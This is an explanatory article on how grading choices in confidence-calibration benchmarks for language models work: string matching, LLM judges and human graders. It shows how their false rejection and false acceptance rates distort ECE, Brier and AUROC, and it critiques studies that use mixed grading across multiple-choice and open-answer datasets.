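# Uniform and mixed grading in benchmarks of language-model confidence

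## How confidence is measured and why it needs a grader

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People use these models to answer questions, and some of the answers are wrong. A confidence score is a number that expresses how likely an answer is to be correct. If the scores are reliable, a person can act on the high-scoring answers and check the rest. Researchers test the scores' reliability on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They most often test calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

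A test of a language model's confidence needs a grader to decide whether each answer counts as correct. The grader can be a string rule, a language model or a person. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice and others ask for free text, and many studies use a different grader for each format, which is called mixed grading. Under uniform grading, one grader with one set of instructions marks every item in the study. The choice matters because the test compares the model's confidence with the grader's marks, which are not always correct.

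### From question to summary number

Suppose a model is asked which city houses the headquarters of the United Nations, and it answers "NYC". The experimenter obtains a confidence score for that answer, say 0.9. The grader then compares "NYC" with the reference answer, "New York City", and records a correctness label of 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. A reference answer is the answer, or list of answers, that the dataset treats as correct. After hundreds or thousands of questions, a formula combines all the pairs of scores and labels into one number.

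Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that measuring calibration requires little. The standard formulas use a confidence score and a correctness label for each answer, and most benchmarks in use already supply both. Yet they found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They add that both inputs are still hard to define for open-ended text, where many different answers are valid.

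There are two main kinds of confidence score. Verbalized confidence is the probability of being correct that a model states in words or numbers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) popularised a prompt for a best guess and the probability that it is right, so the reply to the example would be "NYC" on one line and "0.9" on the next. Token confidence is computed from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (word fragments) of its answer. If it writes "NYC" as "NY" with probability 0.84 and then "C" with probability 0.96, a common method takes the geometric mean, √(0.84 × 0.96) ≈ 0.90, so that long answers do not score low just because they are long.

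Both numbers can change even when the answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before each answer. Average token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. Tian and colleagues had found that verbalized confidence was typically better calibrated than the model's own probabilities in chat models such as GPT-4. Kim and Kang could reverse the result of such a comparison in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset by changing the preceding text.

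### Four formulas and ten answers

A small invented example shows how the formulas work. A model answers ten questions. Its confidence is 0.9 on five of them, and four of those answers are correct, including "NYC". Its confidence is 0.4 on the other five, and two of those answers are correct. Accuracy is therefore 0.6.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. With *n* answers in all, and *n_b* of them in group *b*:

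$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here acc is the share of correct answers in a group and conf is the group's mean confidence. The high group has a gap of |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.1 and the low group has a gap of |0.4 − 0.4| = 0. Each group contains half the answers, so ECE is 0.05.

Root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end, which gives large gaps more weight:

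$$\mathrm{RMSCE}=\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr)^2}$$

On the toy set, this measure is √(0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.071. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of very hard academic questions, reported values above 70% for every model initially tested.

Both formulas depend on how the analyst forms the groups, which varies between papers. Kim and Kang use ten groups of equal width on the confidence scale. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compute the root-mean-square error over twenty groups. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, puts 100 predictions in each group. The number of answers also affects the result. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a simple classifier to read confidence from a model's internal activations.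 Its ECE was 0.015 on a pool of 10,000 answers, but between 0.028 and 0.053 on ten samples of 500 from that pool. The same model can therefore look worse calibrated on a small dataset than on a large one.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence *p_i* and its label *y_i*, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

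A correct answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.4, a correct answer adds 0.36 and a wrong one adds 0.16. The ten terms sum to 2.05, so the score is 0.205. A model that guesses at random among four options and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used that figure as the baseline for 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The best two scored 0.103, and five did worse than the baseline.

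AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(p^{+}>p^{-})+\tfrac12\Pr(p^{+}=p^{-})$$

The toy set has six correct and four wrong answers, which make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Counting each tie as half gives a score of 17/24 ≈ 0.708. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

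AUROC uses only the ranking of the answers, while the other three measures use the confidence values themselves and so depend on the level of accuracy. In the toy set, halving every confidence raises ECE from 0.05 to 0.275, and counting every wrong answer twice, which lowers accuracy to 0.43, raises it to 0.19. AUROC stays at 0.708 in both cases. If the model instead stated 0.6 for all ten answers, its ECE would be zero because its accuracy is 0.6, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because identical scores cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Matta and colleagues make this constant predictor their first argument against relying on calibration alone.

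The Brier score responds to both failures. *AugMix* notes that it equals the squared root-mean-square error plus a term that measures how mixed the right and wrong answers are within each group. In the toy set, the first term is 0.005 and the second is 0.200. For the constant predictor, the first term is zero and the second rises to 0.240.

### Who or what marks the answers

Every formula above takes the label *y* as given. In multiple-choice tests, the label usually comes from letter matching, in which a rule checks the model's choice of A, B, C or D against the answer key. If "New York City" is option B and the model writes "B", spelling doesn't matter, but the experimenter still has to decide how to treat a reply with no readable letter. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count such a reply as a random guess at 25% confidence, because dropping it would make models that refuse hard questions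 look better than they are.

Free-text answers are harder to grade. Exact match accepts an answer only if it equals a reference answer after light clean-up. Kim and Kang's clean-up puts everything in lower case and replaces every character except unaccented letters and digits with a space. Containment also accepts an answer that contains the reference or is contained in it. Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE, first developed for judging summaries, measure how much wording the two texts share. ROUGE-L, a common version, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, then combines its share of the answer and its share of the reference into a score from 0 to 1. AUROC needs a yes-or-no label, so researchers must also choose a cut-off for counting an answer as correct. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and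 colleagues, 2025) lists studies whose ROUGE cut-offs run from 0.1 to 1.0. It also lists graders that compare numerical representations of meaning, which need a cut-off too.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades an answer as correct or incorrect, given the question and usually a reference answer. Its instructions cover details such as which spellings and numbers to accept. In *HybridResearcher* (2026), a paper on research agents, the judge is instructed to accept "Hyong Won Choong" for "Hyung Won Chung" and "1.73" for a height of 1.73 metres, but not "1.75". Human graders also follow instructions. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), they mark "December" wrong when the reference is "December 20", but allow harmless extra detail.

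When "New York City" is the only reference answer, the graders disagree about which answers are correct. In the ROUGE-L column below, answers are marked correct if they score 0.5 or more. The last column assumes that the person or judge makes no mistakes.

| Answer | Exact match | Containment | ROUGE-L | Person or LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "NYC" | wrong | wrong | wrong (0.00) | correct |
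| "The United Nations has its headquarters in New York City" | wrong | correct | wrong (0.46) | correct |
| "York" | wrong | correct | correct (0.50) | wrong |

Exact match accepts "NYC" if the dataset lists it as an alias, so a longer list of reference answers helps. But no list covers every correct answer. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) gives the example of a request to name three cities in Europe, to which two correct answers may have no word in common.

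### Two kinds of marking error

A grader's false rejection rate is the share of correct answers it marks wrong, and its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it marks correct. In the table, exact match falsely rejects "NYC" and containment falsely accepts "York".

String-matching rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found that they often reject answers people consider right and rarely accept answers people consider wrong. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) traced most failures of exact match to variations in how the model had written the answer. More recent audits had similar results. Xi and colleagues used string matching to screen 200 answers that an LLM judge had already marked, and it flagged 19 of the judge's verdicts. On review, 18 of those verdicts were correct, and the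 flags had been caused by such things as a missing alias or an accent. In the one real error, the judge had accepted a wrong answer because it took two different South African football stadiums for one. In *ListQA* (2026), which compared graders with human labels on 3,313 items from lists, an LLM judge agreed with people 92.8% of the time, more often than a ROUGE cut-off did.

An agreement figure of that kind doesn't show whether the judge's errors run mostly in one direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement between an LLM judge and human raters on legal questions. The raters found 72.0% of the answers correct. The judge rejected answers the raters had accepted in 10.8% of all cases, and accepted answers they had rejected in 0.9%. The false rejection rate is therefore 10.8/72.0, or 15%, and the false acceptance rate is 0.9/28.0, or about 3%. Accuracy according to the judge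 was 62.1%, so a model whose average confidence correctly matched the human figure of 72% would look overconfident by about ten points.

The toy set shows the same effect on all four measures. Suppose the grader uses exact match and rejects "NYC", which the model gave with confidence 0.9. The answer and the confidence are unchanged, but the share marked correct in the high-confidence group falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and ECE triples. The last column shows the results if the grader instead rejects one of the two correct answers given with confidence 0.4.

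| | True labels | "NYC" (0.9) rejected | Correct answer at 0.4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.071 | 0.212 | 0.158 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.285 | 0.185 |
| AUROC | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.800 |

The two mistakes lower accuracy and raise ECE by the same amounts, but they have opposite effects on AUROC and on the Brier score. Rejecting a correct answer given with high confidence makes the model's confidence look less informative than it is, and rejecting a hesitant one makes it look more informative. Wrong labels can therefore change AUROC, even though a change in the share of correct answers does not by itself. False acceptance can be harder to notice. If the grader accepts the one wrong answer at 0.9, the high group goes from overconfident by 0.1 to underconfident by 0.1, so ECE stays at exactly 0.05 while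 AUROC rises to 0.857.

Santilli and colleagues analyse the effect of marking errors mathematically. Errors that are independent of the confidence scores add noise and may pull AUROC towards 0.5, but they do not favour one method of measuring confidence over another. If the errors correlate with confidence, they systematically distort the comparison, and more data does not remove the distortion.

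One grading error in ten answers is a high rate. When Xi and colleagues checked the labels on 500 answers and corrected two, the ECE of all three confidence scores they compared stayed the same to three decimal places. A good grader's errors can thus leave a result almost unchanged, but the ten-point shortfall in *Beyond Case Law* is a much larger discrepancy.

### What "confounded" means

A comparison is confounded when two possible causes vary together, so the result could be due to either. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gives an example that doesn't involve grading. On translations of the same multiple-choice questions, the AUROC of token confidence was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in 16 African languages. The models' confidence may be worse at separating right from wrong answers in those languages, or the questions may be harder for the models in them. When Grimbly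 kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched, the gap almost disappeared, because English confidence also ranked those questions poorly. When questions were matched by their difficulty in English, most of the gap remained, but accuracy in the African languages was still lower at almost every level, so this comparison could not separate the two explanations either.

Mixed grading creates the same difficulty. Suppose a study reports an ECE of 0.05 on a multiple-choice dataset graded by letter matching and 0.15 on an open-answer dataset graded by an LLM judge. The model may be more overconfident when it writes its own answers. Or it may be equally well calibrated on both datasets, and the judge may have rejected some correct answers, just as one rejected "NYC" raised the toy set's ECE from 0.05 to 0.15. Because the dataset and the grader changed together, the two ECE values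 alone cannot show how much of the difference comes from each.

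## A worked example: one model, two datasets, three ways of grading

Because the true accuracy is known in an invented example, the grader's effect on the results can be separated from the model's. Suppose a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 open ones, gets 700 right in each set, and states 75% confidence every time. Its overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) is 0.05 in both sets. Its ECE is also 0.05, because all the answers have the same confidence and so fall into one group. A perfect grader would produce the same results on both datasets, so any difference below comes from grading.

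### From true accuracy to observed accuracy

Observed accuracy is the share of answers that the grader marks correct. It includes the correct answers that the grader accepts and the wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. If *a* is the true accuracy, *r* the false rejection rate and *f* the false acceptance rate, then

$$a_{\mathrm{obs}} = a(1-r) + (1-a)f$$

If an LLM judge rejects 10% of correct open answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, it passes 630 of the 700 correct answers and 15 of the 300 wrong ones. Observed accuracy is then 0.645, so the model appears overconfident by 0.105, about twice its true overconfidence.

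Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the same equation in medical-testing terms, where 1 − *r* is a test's sensitivity and 1 − *f* its specificity. False rejections lower the observed accuracy by *ar*, and false acceptances raise it by (1 − *a*)*f*. The two cancel when *a* equals *f*/(*r* + *f*). In Lee and colleagues' example, a judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, so the two cancel at an accuracy of 75%. That judge overstates the accuracy of a model below 75% and understates the accuracy of a model above it.

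The example needs error rates for four pairings of grader and dataset:

| Grader and dataset | *r* | *f* | Observed accuracy | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter matching, multiple choice | 0 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.050 |
| Exact match, open answers | 0.42 | 0 | 0.406 | 0.344 |
| LLM judge, open answers | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.645 | 0.105 |
| LLM judge, multiple choice | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.696 | 0.054 |

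The rates are assumptions, but they resemble measured ones. The 42% comes from a pilot study by Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, where exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. The judge's assumed error rates on open answers are, if anything, too low. In a later sample by Feng and colleagues, a judge giving yes-or-no verdicts had a false rejection rate of 19.8% and a false acceptance rate of 2.7%, and the judge in *Beyond Case Law* rejected 15% of correct legal answers. Error rates near 1% are plausible when the answer is a letter or a single number. In the benchmark *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which used GPT-5 as its judge, the judge's verdict matched that of an exact rule on 99.31% of 70,431 answers to questions with an integer solution.

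### The three designs compared

A study could grade the two datasets in three ways. It could use exact match for both, which for multiple choice means letter matching. It could match letters for multiple choice and have an LLM judge grade the open answers, which is mixed grading. Or it could have the judge grade both.

| Design | Overconfidence, multiple choice | Overconfidence, open answers | False difference |
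|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match everywhere | 0.050 | 0.344 | 0.294 |
| Letter matching plus a judge | 0.050 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| One judge everywhere | 0.054 | 0.105 | 0.051 |

Using exact match to grade both datasets is a uniform design, and it produces by far the largest false difference. A reader would conclude that the model becomes badly overconfident when it has to write its own answers. Mixed grading cuts that false difference by more than four-fifths because it replaces a poor grader of open answers with a better one.

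Moving from mixed grading to one judge reduces the false difference between open answers and multiple choice by only 0.004, from 0.055 to 0.051. This reduction comes from the judge's few mistakes on multiple choice, which raise that figure from the correct 0.050 to 0.054, while the figure for open answers stays at 0.105. If the judge accepted 5% of wrong multiple-choice answers instead of 1%, the multiple-choice figure would fall to 0.042 and the false difference would grow to 0.063, slightly worse than with mixed grading.

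These results depend on the assumed rates. With the 19.8% and 2.7% that Feng and colleagues measured, the model would appear overconfident by about 0.18 on open answers, and the false difference would be about 0.13 with mixed grading or with one judge. The Brier score rises with apparent overconfidence. Its true value is 0.2125 in both datasets, but on open answers it rises to 0.240 with the judge and 0.3595 with exact match. AUROC stays at 0.5 in every design because the model's confidence never varies.

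### The same rule and the same error rates

A uniform rule can still have unequal error rates, because *r* and *f* depend on the answers as well as on the rule. Exact match grades the letter "B" reliably but often misgrades a full sentence. Its error rates vary even among open answers. It rejected 42% of correct answers in the pilot by Feng and colleagues, but about 82% in their later sample, which came from five other question-answering systems.

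Medical researchers have long known of the same problem in diagnostic tests. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test errs most often on people close to the diagnostic cut-off, so its error rates depend on how many such people a population contains. They simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease, and the same test detected 85% of cases in the one with many borderline people and 98% in the one with few. In grading, an open answer can be borderline, such as "December" for "December 20", but a multiple-choice letter seldom is. In line with this, *CompassVerifier* (2025) tested models as graders on seven types of answer and found that most did well on multiple choice, the easiest type.

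A judge's error rates can also vary within one format. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) gave one judge, Mistral Large, the same instructions for questions from four subjects of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The table shows its error rates on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. The last column applies those rates to the invented model, whose true overconfidence is 0.05.

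| Subject | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Apparent overconfidence of the invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.012 | 0.605 | −0.123 |
| Mathematics | 0.053 | 0.431 | −0.042 |
| Law | 0.158 | 0.658 | −0.037 |
| Engineering | 0.350 | 0.204 | 0.234 |

With the same judge and prompt, the model would look underconfident in biology and heavily overconfident in engineering. The gap of 0.357 is larger than the one exact match produced. But Fiedler's judge had an unusually hard task, because it had to decide whether the model's reasoning led to the correct option without being given the final letter or the reference answer. A judge given the reference answer should err less, so a spread in error rates this wide is possible but may not be typical.

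Equal error rates would remove the false difference from the invented example, but only because the true accuracy is the same in both datasets. Suppose instead that a model is perfectly calibrated on two datasets, with accuracy and confidence both at 0.9 on the easy one and 0.5 on the hard one. If a judge had *r* = 0.10 and *f* = 0.05 on each dataset, the measured accuracies would be 0.815 and 0.475. The model would appear overconfident by 0.085 on the easy dataset and by 0.025 on the hard one. *RoB-SPEO*, a tool for assessing studies of workplace hazards, notes that classification errors at equal rates nearly always shrink an estimated effect, while unequal rates can bias it in either direction. The accuracy gap here does shrink, from 0.40 to 0.34, but a calibration gap is different because it compares accuracy with confidence, and the grader's errors change only the accuracy.

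### What a uniform rule is still good for

Most studies do not measure *r* and *f*, so their readers cannot do the calculation above. If a study grades every dataset by the same rule, a change of rule cannot explain a difference between datasets. The remaining explanation from grading is that the rule may err at different rates on different datasets, which a researcher can investigate by checking a sample of verdicts from each.

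*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on the foundations of early reading, grades multiple-choice and short answers differently. Six text patterns are used to extract the multiple-choice answers. If none matches, a judge decides the item or it is left out of the accuracy figure, and it never counts as wrong. Three judges from different companies grade the short answers by majority vote. Each choice is reasonable for its format, but a reader comparing accuracy across formats has to account for all these differences.

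Even a single grader can apply more than one rule. *xVerify* (2025) describes a model trained to check answers, and its instructions set a different standard for each type of question. Names, places and dates must match the reference strictly, while a full sentence only needs the same meaning. In multiple choice, if a model writes one option's letter with another option's text, the grader goes by the text. A study that used such a grader throughout would still apply a stricter standard to some datasets than to others. Kim and Kang advise researchers to fix and report the whole measurement protocol before comparing calibration, and list the correctness rule among the choices that can change which confidence score looks better.

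### Other reasons why two datasets differ

Even with perfect grading, a model's calibration would often differ between two datasets, partly because one is harder. If the invented model were right on only half of the open questions and still stated 75%, its true overconfidence there would be 0.25, and its overconfidence as measured with the judge would be 0.275. Under mixed grading, the measured gap between open answers and multiple choice would be 0.225, of which 0.20 would be real. Grimbly's comparison of English and African languages had this problem even though the grader did not change.

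Researchers can try to hold accuracy constant. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) compares models after reweighting each one's answers so that all the models have the same distribution of outcomes. Researchers could reweight datasets the same way, but the outcomes would still be the grader's labels, so the adjustment would treat a strictly graded dataset as if it were a hard one.

Lucky guesses are another cause. Suppose the invented model can answer 600 of the multiple-choice questions without guessing and picks at random among four options for the other 400. About 100 of those guesses will be correct, for a total of about 700. Without the options, it would get 600 right, and its overconfidence would rise from 0.05 to 0.15. This real difference of 0.10 is nearly twice the false one under mixed grading.

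Answer options can help a model in ways other than lucky guessing. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It was right on 41% of MMLU-Pro, where random guessing gives 10%. The incorrect options evidently differ from the correct ones in ways a model can learn.

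In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) measured the combined effect of listing options by asking six models, now old, the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA with and without four answer options. The same LLM judge graded both versions. With the options, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35.1% to 73.4%, and its ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037. Random guessing on the questions it had missed would have raised its accuracy only to about 51%, so it must also have recognised some answers or eliminated wrong options.

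The formula for observed accuracy can be used to check whether grading explains that result. Suppose GPT-4o's true accuracy was 73.4% in both versions, and the judge made no mistakes when options were present. For observed accuracy to be 35.1% without options, the judge would have had to reject at least 52% of the correct answers. That is unlikely, because Chhikara found substantial agreement between the judge and human graders in a small check, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.82. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the format.

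The number of answer options also matters. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) compared two sets of factual statements, BEAR and FACTOR. In both, a model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability, so nobody has to interpret any text. Calibration error was much higher on FACTOR, which has four options per item, than on BEAR, which has more on average. When the researchers sampled BEAR items with only five options, models with similar accuracy had similar calibration error across the two sets. For example, GPT-2 Large had 49.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.33 on BEAR, while OPT-6.7B had 49.3% and 0.323 on FACTOR.

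Wrong or incomplete references are harder to classify, because they cause marking errors that changing the grader may not fix. The invented example assumes that letter matching never errs, but if the answer key names the wrong option, letter matching will mark a correct choice wrong. In open datasets, the usual fault is that the reference list omits a valid answer. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* reports that, during development, many models kept giving a valid synonym that was missing from the list of expected answers. Feng and colleagues checked answers against facts instead of references, and estimated that about 30% of the answers one dataset had labelled incorrect were correct. An LLM judge given only the reference list tends to repeat such errors, so the same judge will have a lower false rejection rate on a dataset with a more complete list.

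### Comparisons that mixed grading leaves sound

Mixed grading is a problem for comparisons between datasets, but a comparison of two models on one dataset still uses a single grader. Suppose a second model is right on 60% of the open questions. Under the judge with *r* = 0.10 and *f* = 0.05, the first model scores 0.645 and the second scores 0.560. The measured gap is 0.085 instead of the true 0.10, but the order is correct. Fiedler shows more generally that the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *r* − *f* if the error rates are the same for both models.

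Calibration comparisons are slightly less safe. If both models state 75%, the judge's grades give overconfidence of 0.105 and 0.190 instead of 0.05 and 0.15, which is still the right order. But if each model states its own true accuracy, and so is perfectly calibrated, the judge's grades give 0.055 and 0.040, making the more accurate model look worse by 0.015. An error of that size matters only when the models are close in calibration.

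The condition of equal error rates can fail. In Fiedler's biology questions, Mistral Large rejected about 25% of the correct answers by Gemma 3 12B but only about 1% of those by Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points ahead, but the judge's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. A judge's error rates can depend on the record of an agent's steps, so researchers cannot in general measure them on one agent and assume they hold for another. The same caution applies to formulas that correct a score for the judge's errors. With exact match, a difference in style is enough to make the error rates unequal, because a model that answers in sentences will have more correct answers rejected than one that replies in a word or two.

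Comparisons that keep the answers fixed avoid this difficulty. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models to judge answers framed either as a user's input or as the model's own output. Confidence was higher when the answer was framed as the model's own on multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and open questions, where the increase reached 19.6%. The grader doesn't affect that number, which involves only confidence. ECE also rose in each format, by up to 14.2% in mathematics and 18.1% on the open questions. ECE depends on correctness labels, but the two framings can share the same labels because framing doesn't change whether an answer is correct. It is therefore much safer to claim that the effect has this direction within each dataset than to claim that it is larger on open questions than in mathematics.

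## Calibration studies that match letters for multiple choice and use an LLM judge for open answers

Many calibration studies use letter matching for multiple-choice questions and an LLM judge for open ones. Three linked studies, published between 2024 and 2026, show how this mixed grading spread. The second and third kept the method but replaced the judge with a newer model, and the only figure they cite for agreement with human graders comes from the first study.

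### Where the practice started

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained language models to estimate whether an answer was correct. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and a second version without the options, so that a model had to write the answer. For multiple choice, a string rule compared the first token of the reply with the correct letter. For open answers, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and it returned yes or no.

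They had considered grading open answers by a form of containment, but it rejects "Daoism" when the reference is "Taoism" and accepts a long reply that lists several wrong answers along with the right one. It would also accept "a bank run" when the question asks for the word for moving quickly on foot and the reference is "run".

Kapoor and colleagues found that on multiple choice, the probability a model gave to its chosen letter often separated right from wrong answers better in stronger models. On open questions, a score computed from the token probabilities of the whole answer was generally a poor guide to correctness, even in strong models. They attribute this to the many ways of phrasing one answer, which split the probability. The explanation is plausible, but the grader changed along with the format, and random marking errors by GPT-3.5 Turbo would also have pulled AUROC on the open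 questions towards 0.5.

### What the 4.5% figure measures

To compare graders, Kapoor and colleagues had LLaMA-2 13B-chat answer open questions from five MMLU subjects, and some of the authors graded the answers by hand. The table shows how far the model's accuracy under each automatic grader was from its accuracy under human grading, in percentage points.

| Subject | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Substring match |
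|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 14.5 | 2.3 | 22.8 |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | 14.8 | 12.4 |
| World religions | 1.8 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Anatomy | 1.5 | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| Chemistry | 1.0 | 5.4 | 13.8 |
| Average | 4.5 | 8.7 | 16.8 |

The 4.5 at the bottom of the GPT-4 column is the "4.5% average difference" that later papers quote. But Kapoor and colleagues labeled their data with GPT-3.5 Turbo rather than GPT-4 to save time and money, and its average error was 8.7 points.

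GPT-4 was the better judge on average, but it was much worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo in philosophy, where its error was 14.5 points against 2.3. GPT-4's mean error on the other four subjects was only 2.0 points.

The 4.5% figure compares two accuracy totals, in which false rejections and false acceptances can cancel, so it is only a minimum for the share of wrong verdicts. The table gives the size of each difference but not its direction, so a reader cannot tell whether GPT-4 was too strict or too lenient, or predict which way its errors would move ECE.

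### Whether the check carries over to later judges

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, introduced CCPS, a confidence method that nudges the internal state from which a model produced each token and measures how easily the token changes. A small classifier turns those measurements into a probability that the answer is correct. Like Kapoor and colleagues, the researchers graded multiple-choice answers by matching option letters and open answers with an LLM judge, but they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They justified the choice by citing the earlier comparison with human graders and the release of more capable models since then.

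Most of the same researchers then built a larger benchmark. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 responses from six models that write out long chains of reasoning, using questions on mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. They again graded multiple choice by string matching, and used GPT-5-nano to grade open answers. To support the use of a judge, they cite the 4.5% figure and several studies that had followed the same practice, including their own CCPS paper, which had relied on Kapoor and colleagues' check. They also argue that the judge's task is narrow, because it only compares an answer with a reference and needs no knowledge of the subject. They list the use of a judge instead of expert human annotation as a limitation.

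GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano may well be better than GPT-4 at this task, but they are the small, cheap members of their model families, so their later release does not guarantee it. The instructions also changed. The CCPS prompt instructs the judge not to penalise spelling or phrasing, while the benchmark's prompt instructs it to check whether each step of the reasoning "exactly matches" the reference and then give a final grade. The answers changed even more, from short replies by one 13-billion-parameter model to reasoning of up to 4,096 tokens about subjects such as financial reports. GPT-4's result in philosophy is a reason not to assume that a judge's average error will hold on new material, so the 4.5% is not an estimate of either later judge's error.

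One set of labels in the reasoning benchmark shows why a fresh check would be useful. On the training questions from GSM8K, which are grade-school arithmetic problems with open answers, three of the models were 97% correct according to the labels, while Magistral Small, which is larger than all three, was 14% correct. Yet Magistral Small scored 87% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, where the smallest of the three scored 81%.

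Magistral Small may have failed at the arithmetic, since the researchers had set a strong penalty on repeated tokens to stop it from looping, and arithmetic often repeats digits. Or the judge may have missed correct answers, since it found no intermediate result in 63% of the model's reasoning steps on these problems. A person could probably tell which happened by reading a few dozen responses. The benchmark's confidence estimators are trained on these labels, so labeling errors would affect more than this model's score.

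### One set of questions in two formats

The CCPS study allows an unusually close comparison between formats because MMLU-CHOICE and MMLU-OE are multiple-choice and open versions of the same 14,042 MMLU questions. Subject matter therefore cannot explain a difference in results. But the grader still changes with the format. A string rule checks a single letter in MMLU-CHOICE, while GPT-4o-mini judges an answer of up to 30 tokens in MMLU-OE.

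The table gives each model's accuracy and the ECE of two confidence scores. CCPS is the trained method described above. For P(True), which needs no training, the researchers ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability it gives to "yes". Each ECE is an average over the 57 subjects.

| Model | Accuracy, choice | Accuracy, open | CCPS ECE, choice | CCPS ECE, open | P(True) ECE, choice | P(True) ECE, open |
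|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4% | 30.1% | 0.065 | 0.080 | 0.359 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.6% | 45.5% | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.470 | 0.339 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.0% | 45.1% | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.421 | 0.280 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.8% | 48.5% | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.440 | 0.363 |

Accuracy is 32 to 35 percentage points lower on the open version, and marking errors are very unlikely to explain all of the gap. If Llama 3.1 8B had really answered 64.4% of the open questions correctly, the judge would have had to reject at least 53% of its correct answers. For the other three models the figure is between 41% and 44%.

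Marking errors could still explain part of the gap. If GPT-4o-mini rejected 15% of correct answers, like the judge in *Beyond Case Law*, and accepted no wrong ones, the true open accuracy of Qwen2.5 32B would be 57.1%, and grading would account for about 9 of the 33 points. If the model guessed at random whenever it did not know an answer, lucky guesses among four options would account for about 6 more. The remaining 19 or so would have to come from other effects of removing the options. Some questions may lose part of their meaning without the options, which is why Khanmohammadi and colleagues say they did not make an open version of the harder benchmark MMLU-Pro.

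CCPS has higher ECE on the open version for all four models, while P(True) has lower ECE on it for all four, so the results don't show which format has better calibration in general. Marking errors could contribute to either pattern. Marking correct answers wrong lowers measured accuracy, which makes an overconfident score look worse calibrated and an underconfident one look better.

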